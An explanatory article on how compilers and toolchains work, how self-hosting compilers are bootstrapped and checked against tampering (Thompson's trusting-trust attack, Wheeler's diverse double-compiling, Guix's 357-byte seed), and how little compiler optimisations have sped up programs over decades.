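# Compilers, self-hosting toolchains and the limits of software tool productivity

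## What are compilers and toolchains, and how is programming output counted?

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text in which people (and lately AI systems) write and read programs, into another form. That form is usually a binary, which is the same program written as numeric instructions that a processor can run. A compiler is part of a toolchain, the set of programs that turns source code into running software. The toolchain also includes an assembler, a linker, and tools for building and testing. Programmers have written such tools since the 1950s and have used each generation of them to write the next. It is hard to say how much faster this has made programming, partly because engineers have never agreed on how to count what a programmer produces.

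### From source code to binary

The sum 40 + 2 is small enough to follow all the way down. Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets it up as a function (a named piece of a program) in the language C:

```
int adder2(int a) {
    return a + 2;
}
```

The rest of the program sets x to 40, passes x to adder2, and prints the answer with printf, a ready-made function for printing text. The programmer types `gcc -o adder adder.c` and gets a new file, adder, which prints "x is: 42" when it runs.

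GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is a free and widely used set of compilers. According to its manual, the `gcc` command normally does preprocessing, compilation, assembly and linking. *The Compiler and Toolchain* (Blanton and Alphonce, 2023) describes what people usually call the "C compiler" as a driver that runs a chain of separate tools, only one of which is a compiler in the strict sense.

The preprocessor works on the text alone. It removes comments and pastes in other files that the program names at its top, in this case a file that declares the standard printing functions. The compiler then translates the C into assembly language, a readable notation for the instructions of one family of processors. Here most of the real translation happens. The assembler's job is much simpler: according to Swarthmore College's *Tools for examining different phases of compiling and running a C program*,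 it mostly swaps each assembly instruction for one machine instruction. Machine code is the numeric form, and programmers usually write its bytes in hexadecimal (base 16). For adder2, the two forms line up like this:

| Machine code | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | push %rbp | saves the calling function's position marker |
| 48 89 e5 | mov %rsp,%rbp | sets a new marker for adder2 |
| 89 7d fc | mov %edi,-0x4(%rbp) | copies the 40 from a register into memory |
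| 8b 45 fc | mov -0x4(%rbp),%eax | copies it back, into a different register |
| 83 c0 02 | add $0x2,%eax | adds 2 |
| 5d | pop %rbp | restores the old marker |
| c3 | retq | returns to the calling function |

A register is a tiny storage slot on the processor. Two of the seven instructions, the second copy and the addition, compute `a + 2`, and the other five are housekeeping. The function is fifteen bytes long. The 02 that ends the add instruction is the 2 from the source code.

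Copying the 40 to memory and straight back is unnecessary. The compiler does it because the command did not turn on optimisation, which replaces a program with a faster one that gives the same results. *Compiling C Code* (Koehn, 2018) gives a more striking example, a short program that adds up the numbers from 0 to 99 but never uses the total. With light optimisation on, GCC's output still counts through the loop but no longer does the additions.

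The assembler writes an object file, which holds machine code and data but cannot yet run. In this example, the file contains no code for printf, only a record that the program needs a function of that name. The linker joins the object file to the start-up code and to the C library (the collection of functions that includes printf), and writes the executable. Often the library's code stays in a separate file, which the operating system loads when the program starts. A large program may have thousands of source files, so the toolchain also needs build tools to work out which of them to recompile after a change, and test tools to check that the program still works.

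### High-level languages and interpreters

Assembly is a low-level language because its statements correspond closely to the processor's own instructions. The programmer has to pick the registers and keep track of memory. C is a high-level language by comparison, because the programmer can write `a + 2` without choosing a register. The terms are relative, and many Python programmers would call C low-level.

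A high-level language also lets a program run on more than one kind of machine. The bytes in the table run only on x86-64 processors. According to Stanford University course notes, the same C program can be compiled separately for Linux on an Intel chip and for macOS on an ARM chip. C also makes the programmer declare that `a` is an integer, so a compiler can reject a call that passes something else. Such checks find errors before the program starts, even in parts of it that have never run, according to a textbook from Green Tea Press.

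An interpreter runs source code immediately, without giving the user a translated file to run later. It can still contain a compiler, and Crafting Interpreters' *A Map of the Territory* gives the standard version of Python as an example. Users run their programs directly from source, but Python first compiles the source into bytecode, compact instructions for an imaginary processor, which a program called a virtual machine then carries out. Simulating a processor makes the program slower, but the same bytecode can run on any computer that has the virtual machine.

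### The tool-building loop

Compilers, linkers and interpreters are themselves programs that people wrote with the tools they had. This creates an unusual loop in which programmers use existing tools to write better ones, and the better tools shorten the work of writing the next. Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning that they are written in the language they translate.

Some tools are made for building other tools. Lex and Yacc, which Crafting Interpreters describes, generate parts of a compiler's source code from a more compact description of the language. A change of design can also reduce the work of building compilers. If a team wants compilers for three languages on three kinds of processor, writing each one separately means writing nine compilers. If every language first translates into one shared intermediate form, the team needs only three front ends (from each language to the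 shared form) and three back ends (from the shared form to each processor), and each of these six pieces is smaller than a full compiler. Adding a fourth language then requires one more front end instead of three more compilers.

Better tools help programmers build the next generation of tools faster, but whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how the gain changes from one generation to the next. If, hypothetically, each generation made programmers 20 per cent faster, ten generations would multiply their speed by about six (1.2 to the tenth power is 6.2), and each generation would arrive sooner than the last. If each generation instead brought half the improvement of the one before (20 per cent, then 10, then 5), programmers would never reach one and a half times their starting speed, however many generations followed. Tools improve every year in both cases, and it could be hard to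 tell from any single year which case applies.

A tool's benefit also depends on whose time it saves. A compiler that finishes in one minute instead of ten saves nine minutes of waiting each time it runs. That helps a programmer who compiles forty times a day a great deal, but makes little difference to one who has spent the week working out what the program should do.

### Three ways to count output

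Productivity is output divided by input. In *Defining Productivity in Software Engineering* (2019), Wagner and Deissenboeck observe that the input for software is straightforward, since it is the cost or effort spent. Output involves both the quantity and the quality of the software, and they find no broadly accepted way to measure the two together. In practice, people have relied on three rough counts.

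Lines of code are the oldest of these measures and the easiest to collect, but the count depends on how the code is laid out. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code*, a post on a programming blog, gives the example of `for (i=0; i<100; ++i) printf("hello");`, which prints a word a hundred times. It takes up one line there, but many programmers would spread it over three or four without changing what the computer does.

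Function points measure a program by what it does for its users, whatever language it is written in. Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced them in 1979, and there is now an international standard for counting them. IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis* lists five things to count: inputs, outputs, queries, files the program maintains, and files it shares with other systems. The analyst gives each item points according to its complexity. Under the rules of the International Function Point Users Group, an input is worth 3, 4 or 6 points, an output 4, 5 or 7, and an internal file 7, 10 or 15.

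The third count is the number of delivered features or releases. A release is a version of the software that its makers have made available to users, so this count excludes unreleased work.

The three measures can rank the same work differently. University of St Andrews' *Cross-language productivity comparisons* gives the example of a system built into a machine that would take 5,000 lines in assembly or 1,500 in C. The assembly programmer writes 714 lines a month and finishes in seven months, while the C programmer writes 300 a month and finishes in five. If we suppose the system is a heating controller with one stored table of settings (7 function points), one way to enter new settings (3) and one calculated report (4), it has 14 function points in either language.

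| | Assembly version | C version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Time taken | 7 months | 5 months |
| Lines per month | 714 | 300 |
| Function points | 14 | 14 |
| Function points per month | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Releases | 1, after 7 months | 1, after 5 months |

The assembly programmer is more than twice as productive in lines per month, but the C programmer is 40 per cent more productive in function points per month. They are equal in number of releases, although customers would surely prefer the C version of the heating controller because it was ready two months earlier.

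The odd result for lines arises because the months include all the work on the system, including design and testing, while the lines come from coding alone. A more expressive language reduces the number of lines, so the rest of the work is spread over fewer lines. In the example, moving to C removed 70 per cent of the lines but only 29 per cent of the time. The figures are invented for teaching, so the exact percentages don't matter, but a tool can reduce the work of writing code by much more than it reduces the whole job.

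The count of 14 function points is a reasonable guess. University of Helsinki course material gives average estimates of 320 lines of assembly or 128 lines of C per function point, so a 14-point program would take about 4,500 lines of assembly or 1,800 of C. The same list gives 6 lines per function point for spreadsheets. Paying programmers by the line would therefore discourage them from using the better tool.

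Fewer lines can mean more output even when the language stays the same. In a story about Apple's Lisa computer that evanfarrar (2010) reposted on GitHub, managers in 1982 asked programmers to report each week how many lines they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the Lisa's graphics code so that it ran six times faster and was 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered "-2000" on the form. Function points would not have measured his work much better. They would have given his week a score of zero because the code's inputs and outputs had not changed.

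QSM's *Software Estimation Best Practices* warns that function points suit business systems full of forms and reports, but understate software whose difficulty lies in timing or heavy computation. They might well understate a real heating controller, since nothing in those 14 points reflects the work of switching the boiler at the right moment.

Releases come closest to what users get, but they have no fixed size, so a team can raise its count by splitting one large improvement into ten small ones. Story points, the scores that teams give their own planned features, have a similar problem. Wagner and Deissenboeck note that these scores tend to inflate once somebody treats them as a measure of productivity. The two propose judging software by how well it serves its purpose, which seems right as a definition but is hard to turn into a number comparable across companies or decades. A claim that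 some tool doubled productivity therefore means little until one knows which count doubled. A tool that generates code automatically, for example, can double the lines of code without doing anything for users.

### Faster machines, slower gains in programming

None of these counts has risen as fast as computer speed. Crafting Interpreters says today's machines are a million times as fast as those for which engineers built the first programming languages, but the way people build languages has hardly changed since. Over seventy years, a millionfold gain means a doubling about every three and a half years. If programming had sped up as much, a system that once took seven months to write would now take about eighteen seconds. Long-run measurements from before AI coding tools show no comparable gain.

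Yet programmers benefited from the loop throughout, and they had faster machines to run their tools on. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a major IBM operating system, gave the best-known explanation in 1986. He argued that tools mostly reduce the accidental difficulty of expressing a program and getting it to run, and leave the essential difficulty of deciding exactly what it should do. On that view, the two months saved in the C example were accidental work, and much of the remaining five was work that no compiler could remove.

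## How can a compiler be written in the language it compiles?

The tool-building loop is tightest in a self-hosting compiler, which translates its own source code. A C compiler written in C begins as a text file, which a processor cannot run. Turning that file into a binary takes a working C compiler, which the programmers do not yet have. They solve this by bootstrapping: they get a working translator some other way, use it to translate the new compiler, and from then on use the compiler to translate its own source.

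### Ways to get the first working copy

The most direct way is to write the first compiler in a language that already works on the machine. A team could write a crude C compiler in assembly, use it once to translate the real compiler, which is written in C, and then discard the assembly version. If the team writes the real compiler in a simple subset of C, the crude one only has to handle that subset. Once the real compiler works, its next version can use any feature that the current version can translate.

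An interpreter makes the throwaway compiler unnecessary. It runs the new compiler's source directly, though slowly, and the programmer gives the running compiler its own source as input. Another option is a cross-compiler, which runs on one kind of machine and produces binaries for another, so a machine with no software can receive its first compiler ready-made.

If none of these is available, a person can translate the compiler on paper. Douglas McIlroy did so with TMG, a tool for building compilers. He wrote TMG in its own language, worked out by hand the assembly it would produce from its own source, and typed that assembly into a PDP-7, a small computer.

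### One bootstrap, step by step

T-diagrams help keep track of the three languages that every compiler involves. Each compiler appears as a capital T, with the language it reads on the left arm, the language it produces on the right arm, and the language it is written in on the stem. A computer can run a compiler only if the stem holds that computer's own machine code. When one compiler translates another, only the translated compiler's stem changes.

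Harry Huskey (1962), in *Machine Independence in Compiling*, described a bootstrap that makes a good example. Computer A has a working compiler for a simple language, L, and the compiler's source is also in L. Computer B has no compiler. The programmer takes the source and replaces the tables of instructions for A with tables of instructions for B. Two translations then finish the job:

| Compiler | Reads (left arm) | Produces (right arm) | Written in (stem) |
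|---|---|---|---|
| Existing compiler on A | L | A's machine code | A's machine code |
| Edited source | L | B's machine code | L |
| Result of first translation | L | B's machine code | A's machine code |
| Result of second translation | L | B's machine code | B's machine code |

First, the existing compiler translates the edited source, so the L on the stem becomes A's machine code. The result is a cross-compiler, which runs on A but produces programs for B. The programmer then gives the cross-compiler the same edited source. This time the L on the stem becomes B's machine code, and the programmer can move the result to B. There it can translate any program in L, including its own source, so computer A is no longer needed. The only other code to write is two routines in B's machine code, one to read a line of text and one to write a line.

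### From Hopper's A-0 to LISP

The first program that anyone called a compiler did much less than this. Grace Hopper (1978), in her *Keynote Address* to a conference on the history of programming languages, recalled writing it between October 1951 and May 1952 for the UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer. At the time, programmers copied useful routines from one program into another. Each routine's addresses started at zero, so programmers had to add a number to every address in each copy, and Hopper found that they were bad at both adding and copying. Her program, A-0, did both for them. The programmer supplied a list of "call words" with some specifications, and A-0 fetched the matching routines from a library and joined them into a program. Hopper called it a compiler because it compiled things from a library.

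By today's definitions, A-0 was closer to a linker than a compiler, and it had no language in which Hopper could have written A-0 itself. She built it because programmers had not sped up to match computers. The Harvard Mark I, which she had programmed during the war, did three additions a second, while UNIVAC I did 3,000. Hopper already knew of Betty Holberton's generator, which took a description of some files and wrote a program to sort and merge them, but she remembered people telling her that a computer could not possibly write a program.

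IBM's programmers wrote their 1957 FORTRAN compiler in assembly. The following year, the US Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego began work on NELIAC, a relative of the scientific language Algol. According to Huskey, who helped to create NELIAC, the team had "always" written its translator in NELIAC itself. Something else had to translate the first working copy, and later accounts mention a simplified first version in assembly, but the source that the team maintained was in NELIAC. Huskey said that this made the compiler easy to revise and that its source served as documentation that was never out of date.

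NELIAC also spread quickly from machine to machine. The abstract of *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC* describes the two translations in the table above. The team used the compiler on the laboratory's first machine, the Countess, to make a version that ran there but produced code for the CDC 1604, and then used that version to make one that ran on the 1604 itself. Moving NELIAC to the Datatron 220 required some translation by hand, because that machine handled decimal digits and gave programs no access to individual bits. Huskey estimated that a new machine took up to six months of one person's work, most of it spent changing the part of the compiler that generates instructions. He was designing a shared intermediate language to reduce that work, which is also why later compilers have separate front and back ends.

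The American computer maker Burroughs brought self-hosting into wider use in 1961. It designed its B5000 computer around Algol and wrote the machine's Algol compiler in Algol.

Robert Brayton started a compiler for LISP, a language for early AI research, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1957 and wrote it in assembly. Meanwhile, Klim Maling wrote one in LISP itself. According to Blair, the project apparently dropped Maling's version on the argument that Brayton's would obviously be faster, then had difficulty maintaining Brayton's after he left. *The Compiler in LISP* (1959), an unsigned memo that may be Maling's, argues for the LISP version. Its writer had expected to make major changes to the compiler, found them easier to make in LISP, and planned to run one version of the compiler in the LISP interpreter to compile the next.

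Timothy Hart and Michael Levin carried out that plan in about 1962. In a memo quoted in the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family*, they called the result "the first compiler that has ever compiled itself by being executed interpretively". The phrase "by being executed interpretively" is needed because NELIAC had compiled itself earlier by other means. Olsen, in *The First Lisp Compiler*, points to RUNCIBLE, an early system by Donald Knuth, which may be a rival even for this narrower claim.

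Hart and Levin ran their compiler in the interpreter and had it compile its own LISP source. The output was a machine-language compiler, which became the standard copy. They expected compiled LISP functions to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones, a gap that Olsen attributes partly to an inefficient interpreter. If the compiler sped up by the same factor, a job that took it 40 minutes in the interpreter would take one minute once it was compiled. This weakens the argument for Brayton's assembly version, because a compiler written in LISP is slow only until it has compiled itself, and it stays easier to change.

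### How GCC checks its own build

A compiler can also be tested on its own source. The GCC documentation page *Makefile Targets* describes a three-stage build, the default when GCC will run on the same kind of machine that builds it. The machine's existing compiler translates GCC's source into a first binary, stage 1. Stage 1 translates the same source into stage 2, and stage 2 translates it again into stage 3. The build tools then compare stages 2 and 3, which should match byte for byte.

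Stages 1 and 2 usually don't match, because different compilers produced them, and one may be larger or slower than the other. But both are translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. When the input is GCC's own source, stage 1 produces stage 2 and stage 2 produces stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 should match.

According to an older GCC manual, a mismatch normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is potentially a serious bug. A match shows that the compiler can translate one very large program consistently, and a fourth build would only produce the same bytes again. The source may still contain errors, though. If GCC's programmers made a mistake in the rules for a rare kind of Fortran loop, stages 2 and 3 would still match, because the compiler itself isn't written in Fortran. GCC has separate tests for such errors.

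The check is also not generally possible for a cross-compiler. Its output runs on a different machine, so the computer doing the build can't use it for the next stage.

### What a binary can carry that its source does not show

The comparison has a more worrying gap, because self-hosting compilers pass things down from one binary to the next. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) is the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. The award is computing's best-known prize. The lecture begins with a harmless case.

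C programmers write `\n` in a string to mean "start a new line", and the compiler replaces it with the machine's number for that character. In the C compiler's own source, the line that handles `\n` returns `\n`, and the existing compiler fills in the number when it translates that line, so the source doesn't contain the number.

Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, the escape sequence for a vertical tab, to a language whose compiler is written in that same language. The compiler's source can't use `\v` at first, because the existing binary has no rule for it. The programmer therefore writes the character's number, 11, compiles the source and installs the new binary. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, and the source will compile. The 11 no longer appears in the source, so later compilers built this way produce it for a vertical tab only because each binary puts it into the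 next.

Thompson argued that deliberate tampering could survive in the same way. A tampered compiler could add a hidden way into other programs and add the tampering to each new compiler it built from clean source. Even a careful reading of the source would not reveal it. GCC's comparison would not help either, since stages 2 and 3 could both carry the tampering and still match. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had made such a compiler himself, and credited the idea to an Air Force review of an earlier system's security.

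Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all software and undo much of the benefit of the tool-building loop, which depends on people using tools that others built.

### Checking one compiler with another

For about twenty years there was no good answer. David A. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation that extended his paper of 2005, set out a practical one. It uses a second compiler, preferably one with a separate history, to check the first. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was its own parent (an identical copy compiled it), the test goes like this:

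1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source.
2. Use the resulting binary to translate the same source again.
3. Compare this final binary with the suspect one, bit for bit.

The reasoning is the same as for GCC's stages. The binary from step 1 will differ from the suspect one, but if the suspect binary hasn't been tampered with, both are translations of the same source and should behave alike, so they should produce the same output when they compile that source. If the suspect binary contains added code, a second compiler that doesn't share the tampering won't reproduce it, and the final comparison will fail.

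*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that the method requires the suspect compiler's parent to give the same output every time it translates the same input, so the tester has to deal with details such as embedded dates. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, two different compilers don't have to produce the same binary from the same program. The second compiler can be slow or lack features, provided that it can translate the necessary source. It could even be malicious, as long as that doesn't affect this job. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in advance, but the defender can choose or write the second one later.

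Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC. The GCC test matters most in practice, because a method that worked only on small compilers would protect few people.

Passing the test means that the source accurately describes the binary, but the source may still do something its users would dislike. Wheeler's example is a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which by default added usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled. His method wouldn't normally detect that, but it lets people look for hidden behaviour by reading source code instead of millions of bytes of machine code.

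### Building a system from 357 bytes

Another response is to start from a binary so small that a person can check all of it. The developers of Guix, a free operating system and a tool for installing software, have gone a long way toward this. They build their packages from source, but they need some ready-made binaries, called the seed, to start. The seed used to be about 250 megabytes, which Guix described as practically impossible to audit. According to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), the compilers and other packages now start from a program of 357 bytes, about 24 times the length of the adder2 function in the first section.

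That program, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and skips any comments. Its own source looks much like the table for adder2, with machine code on the left and an explanation on the right. One line has the byte 58 followed by the instruction's name, `POP_EAX`. Because the digits and the bytes correspond exactly, the Guix manual counts the binary as source. Someone with a processor manual could check it byte by byte.

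From there, the developers build a series of tools, each slightly more capable than the last. Hex0 builds hex1, and further small steps lead to assemblers and then to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet builds Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme in about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes comes with a C compiler written in Scheme, which builds a modified version of TinyCC, a small C compiler that can compile itself. TinyCC builds an old version of GCC, which is used to build newer ones. By 2023 this route supported a collection of more than 22,000 packages. It uses several of the usual bootstrapping methods in turn, including a language subset, an interpreter and a compiler written in another language.

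Builds that start from nothing use old versions of GCC because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, so a plain C compiler can no longer build the current version. The GNU C library has needed Python to build since 2018. These changes presumably made the tools easier to maintain, but they added steps for anyone starting from nothing. The old versions may also not work at all on newer processor designs. For example, GCC first supported RISC-V chips in a version that already needed a C++ compiler, so developers had to add that support to an older version.

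The 357-byte figure also excludes some things the build needed. In 2023 Guix still used a ready-made program of about 25 mebibytes, some 73,000 times the size of the seed, to manage the first steps. The full route worked only on x86 processors, the family in most PCs, and the build ran on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. By 2024 another project, live-bootstrap, had found a way to start without an existing kernel.

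The processor itself could still have been tampered with. Thompson warned that tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels. Wheeler thinks his method could in principle extend to hardware, but it depends on a comparison, and checking whether two chips are identical is much harder than checking two files.

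## Does a compiler that compiles itself keep getting better?

A compiler is a program, so a compiler that makes programs faster can also make itself faster by compiling itself, but it gains speed this way only once. Any further gain has to come from someone changing the source, and such changes have sped up compiled programs by only a few per cent a year.

### Why the loop stops

Suppose programmers add an optimisation to a compiler's source. It cuts the running time of compiled programs by 20 per cent, but applying it gives the compiler 10 per cent more work. The old binary takes ten minutes to translate the compiler's source.

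| Round | Translator | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old binary | 10 minutes | Binary A, which runs slowly but produces fast code |
| 2 | Binary A | 11 minutes | Binary B, which runs fast and produces fast code |
| 3 | Binary B | 8.8 minutes | Binary B again, byte for byte |

The old binary lacks the new optimisation, so it compiles the new source into a slow binary, A. But A is a translation of the new source, so it applies the optimisation to everything it compiles, including the compiler itself in round 2. The resulting binary, B, runs faster than A but is no better at optimising. A and B implement the same source, so round 3 just reproduces B, as stage 3 of GCC's build should match stage 2.

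The same thing happens with changes unrelated to speed. Appel (1994), in *Axiomatic Bootstrapping*, considers a compiler whose programmers change which registers it uses to pass values to functions. The first new binary produces programs that pass values the new way, but it still passes them the old way itself. The next binary, which Appel calls the "new new" compiler, also passes values the new way. When a binary compiles the source into an identical copy of itself, the source and binary are a fixed point, and further rounds of compiling don't change the result.

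For the same reason, the speed of a throwaway first compiler hardly matters, as Yallop (2026) notes in the Cambridge lecture *Bootstrapping*. A team that starts with a very slow compiler waits longer but should end up with the same binary as a team that starts with a fast one.

Compiler generators, which are programs that produce compilers, can also reach a fixed point. *Is there a fourth Futamura projection?* (Glück, 2009) discusses Yoshihiko Futamura's 1983 observation that applying a certain kind of program-specialising tool to itself yields a compiler generator that can produce a copy of itself.

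When a compiler compiles itself, it gains from each existing improvement once, but the process doesn't create new ones. An AI system that optimises the code used to train AI is different because it can look for improvements that nobody has written down.

Some compiler tools search for new optimisations. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, describe superoptimisers, which take a fragment of a program and look for a more efficient fragment that does the same thing. In one example, two instructions replace three to isolate the last binary digit of a number and flip it. They propose a cycle in which a superoptimiser finds such replacements in real programs, developers add them to the compiler as general rules, and the search begins again. If the programs include the compiler itself, the cycle does produce something new. But the search covers only small rewrites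 that the rule language can express, and Lopes and Regehr would repeat it only until the compiler performs most of the worthwhile ones, after which someone has to extend the language.

### When an optimisation pays for itself

In the table above, the compiler eventually compiles itself in 8.8 minutes instead of 10. If the optimisation had added 30 per cent to the compiler's work instead of 10, round 2 would have taken 13 minutes and round 3 would have taken 10.4. The compiler would have produced faster programs but taken longer to compile itself than the version it replaced. An optimisation that saves 20 per cent of running time breaks even when it adds 25 per cent to the work.

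Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who created Pascal, judged his compilers by how fast they compiled themselves, according to *Oberon*, a memoir by his former doctoral student Franz. His rule was to accept an optimisation only if it saved at least as much time as it added when the compiler compiled itself. One day he replaced the elegant sorted tree that the compiler used to look up names with a plain list, because a typical stretch of program had too few names to justify the tree. His students were horrified, but the new compiler was smaller and faster.

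Wirth's rule keeps a compiler fast and simple, but it also rules out optimisations that help other programs a great deal and compilers very little, such as most of those for heavy numerical work. Commercial compilers have generally included such optimisations.

### Proebsting's law

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, proposed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. This was a joke about Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of chips doubles every 18 to 24 months, but he supported it with a calculation. It starts from the speed of benchmarks (standard test programs) compiled with and without the compiler's optimisations. The ratio of the two speeds is everything that optimisation contributes. Proebsting assumed that the ratio was about 4 and that people had worked on optimisation for about 36 years. A factor of 4 is two doublings,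 so each took 18 years, which is about 4 per cent a year.

Both numbers were assumptions, and Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, notes that Proebsting picked them to arrive at 18 years. Hardware had still improved far more than compilers. Scott estimates that a program would run about 2.5 times slower if compiled with a 25-year-old compiler instead of a modern one, but almost 80,000 times slower on a 25-year-old computer. Proebsting thought that language researchers might do better to work on something else. "Perhaps programmer productivity is a more fruitful arena," he wrote, as quoted in the blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005).

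Kevin Scott, then at the University of Virginia, ran the experiment. He used SPEC95, a set of benchmarks from an industry consortium, on a workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor. He took the optimised speeds from the best results that the manufacturer, Compaq, had published for a nearly identical machine, and measured the unoptimised speeds himself, averaging three runs.

Optimisation made eight programs that mostly handle whole numbers, including a Go player and a file compressor, 3.3 times as fast on average, with individual results ranging from 2.4 to 5.0. It made nine scientific programs that do floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers) 8.1 times as fast on average. Scott dates the start of optimisation research to 1955 and calculated that the gains since then were about 2.8 per cent a year for the first group and 4.9 per cent for the second. He expected about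 60 per cent a year from hardware.

The floating-point average of 8.1 is shaky, partly because two of the nine programs sped up about 17-fold. Without them, it falls to 5.6, or just under 4 per cent a year. Scott also built the unoptimised floating-point programs with GNU's Fortran compiler, while the optimised results were Compaq's own, so part of the 8.1 may be a difference between two compilers.

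Scott listed four caveats of his own:

- The result holds only for these benchmarks, though he thought them varied enough to represent similar programs.
- One manufacturer's compilers may not contain everything that researchers have invented. Scott reckoned that manufacturers had good reason to use the best ideas.
- Getting the most from a compiler takes careful choice of settings, which is why he used Compaq's published results.
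- The compiler still did some optimisation when he told it not to, so the ratio may be too low.

He answered the last one by pointing out that those leftover techniques dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Even if useful optimisation research began only in the mid-1960s, the gain on integer programs is 3.6 per cent a year.

Lopes and Regehr call comparing a compiler's optimised and unoptimised output an obvious but wrong test of progress, because "unoptimised" has no objective meaning. Making the unoptimised output worse raises the ratio, so compilers seem to have improved. They would rather keep the machine and the benchmarks fixed and change only the compiler's version. This is easy over a few years but hard over decades, since every version has to work on the same machine. They guessed that 4 per cent a year "likely overstates" the gains.

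### Old and new compilers on the same machine

Several people have since run tests closer to the one Lopes and Regehr prefer. In *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, the graphics programmer Arseny Kapoulkine compared versions of LLVM from April 2010 and August 2020. LLVM is a widely used set of compiler parts whose C and C++ compiler is called Clang. He used each version to compile his own library for processing 3D models, which has about 8,500 lines of code.

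Proebsting's law predicts that programs will run 1.5 times as fast after ten and a half years. Kapoulkine found gains of 10 to 20 per cent in most cases, and two of the twelve algorithms in his main test ran slightly slower. Optimised compilation took more than twice as long. He suggested changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing. But he had spent only an evening on the test and warned against reading much into it. He had also tuned the library carefully by hand, which may have left the compiler less to improve.

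GCC's record is similar. In a 2012 blog post, *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time*, Derek Jones analysed nine releases from 2003 to 2010, mostly about a year apart. Integer programs improved by 0.6 per cent per release in 32-bit form and 1.4 per cent in 64-bit form. One group of floating-point programs improved by 12 per cent per release, though with a wide margin of error. Jones doubted that the benchmark he used was still useful, since GCC's developers had been tuning for it for years.

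His data came from Vladimir Makarov, a GCC developer, who later pointed out that such tests miss the new processor features a new GCC often supports, because the standard settings leave them switched off. Makarov (2014), in *The importance of using a fresh version of GCC*, therefore tested three versions at close to their best settings on a recent Intel processor. Between versions 4.2 and 4.8, roughly six years of development, 64-bit integer programs gained 10 per cent and floating-point programs 21 per cent.

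The best long-run result comes from *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025), which covers nine years of GCC, from version 5 to version 14. At a high optimisation setting, the test program ran in 27 per cent less time, making it 37 per cent faster. That is close to Proebsting's rate. But the test program was a single one produced by a benchmark generator, so it may not resemble anything people use.

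In May 2026, Ryan Smith compared LLVM 20 with LLVM 22, released about a year later, on the new SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarks (*The Case For Compilers*, ServeTheHome). On three machines, with Intel, AMD and NVIDIA processors, single-threaded integer scores rose by 3.9 to 5.9 per cent and floating-point scores by 1.5 to 6.9 per cent.

Most of the programs behind those averages barely changed in speed. One that searches encrypted data ran 63 per cent faster on the Intel machine and 129 per cent faster on the NVIDIA machine, and Smith couldn't tell which change in LLVM was responsible. In a suite of fourteen programs, a 129 per cent gain in one would raise the usual average (a geometric mean) by 6 per cent even if the other thirteen didn't change. Phoronix's *LLVM Clang 22 Compiler Performance Largely Unchanged Over Clang 21* (2026) reported little difference on an AMD server with other open-source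 programs.

Converted to yearly rates, the results are:

| Comparison | Period | Gain in program speed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised against unoptimised, whole-number | 45 years | 2.8% |
| Optimised against unoptimised, floating-point | 45 years | 4.9% |
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5, whole-number | 7 years | about 0.6–1.4% |
| GCC 4.2 to 4.8, near-best settings | about 6 years | about 2% whole-number, 3% floating-point |
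| LLVM 2.7 to 11, one library | 10.5 years | about 1–2% |
| GCC 5 to 14, one generated program | 9 years | 3.6% |
| LLVM 20 to 22, SPEC CPU 2026 | about 1 year | 1.5–6.9% |

The programs and machines differ too much to show whether the rate of improvement is falling, as Kapoulkine suspected. But the results show no sign of acceleration, even though the developers of each compiler could use the previous one. Proebsting's 4 per cent seems nearer the top of the range than the middle. His comparison with hardware holds up less well because, as Lopes and Regehr note, processors no longer speed up by 60 per cent a year.

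The newer compilers also compile more slowly. Optimised compilation took about 42 per cent longer with GCC 14 than with GCC 5, and more than twice as long with the newer version in Kapoulkine's test of LLVM. Neither compiler would pass Wirth's test. A few extra minutes of compiling are well worth it for a program that millions of people run, but they slow down the programmer.

### What faster code is worth to programmers

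Bill Pugh, another compiler researcher, gave two answers to Proebsting, which Scott summarises. Nobody will turn down a program that runs 3.3 times as fast when the speed-up is there for the taking. And optimisation can itself raise programmers' productivity, by letting them use high-level language features without making the program too slow. (Lopes and Regehr cite the same piece by Pugh but count him among those who doubt that optimisers are still worth the work.)

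The second answer matters more here. In the adder2 function from the first section, five of the seven instructions were housekeeping. Splitting a calculation into twenty small, clearly named functions adds housekeeping at every call, so a programmer might be tempted to write one long, tangled function instead. An optimising compiler can remove most of this housekeeping by copying the body of a small function into the place that calls it. The readable version then runs about as fast as the long one.

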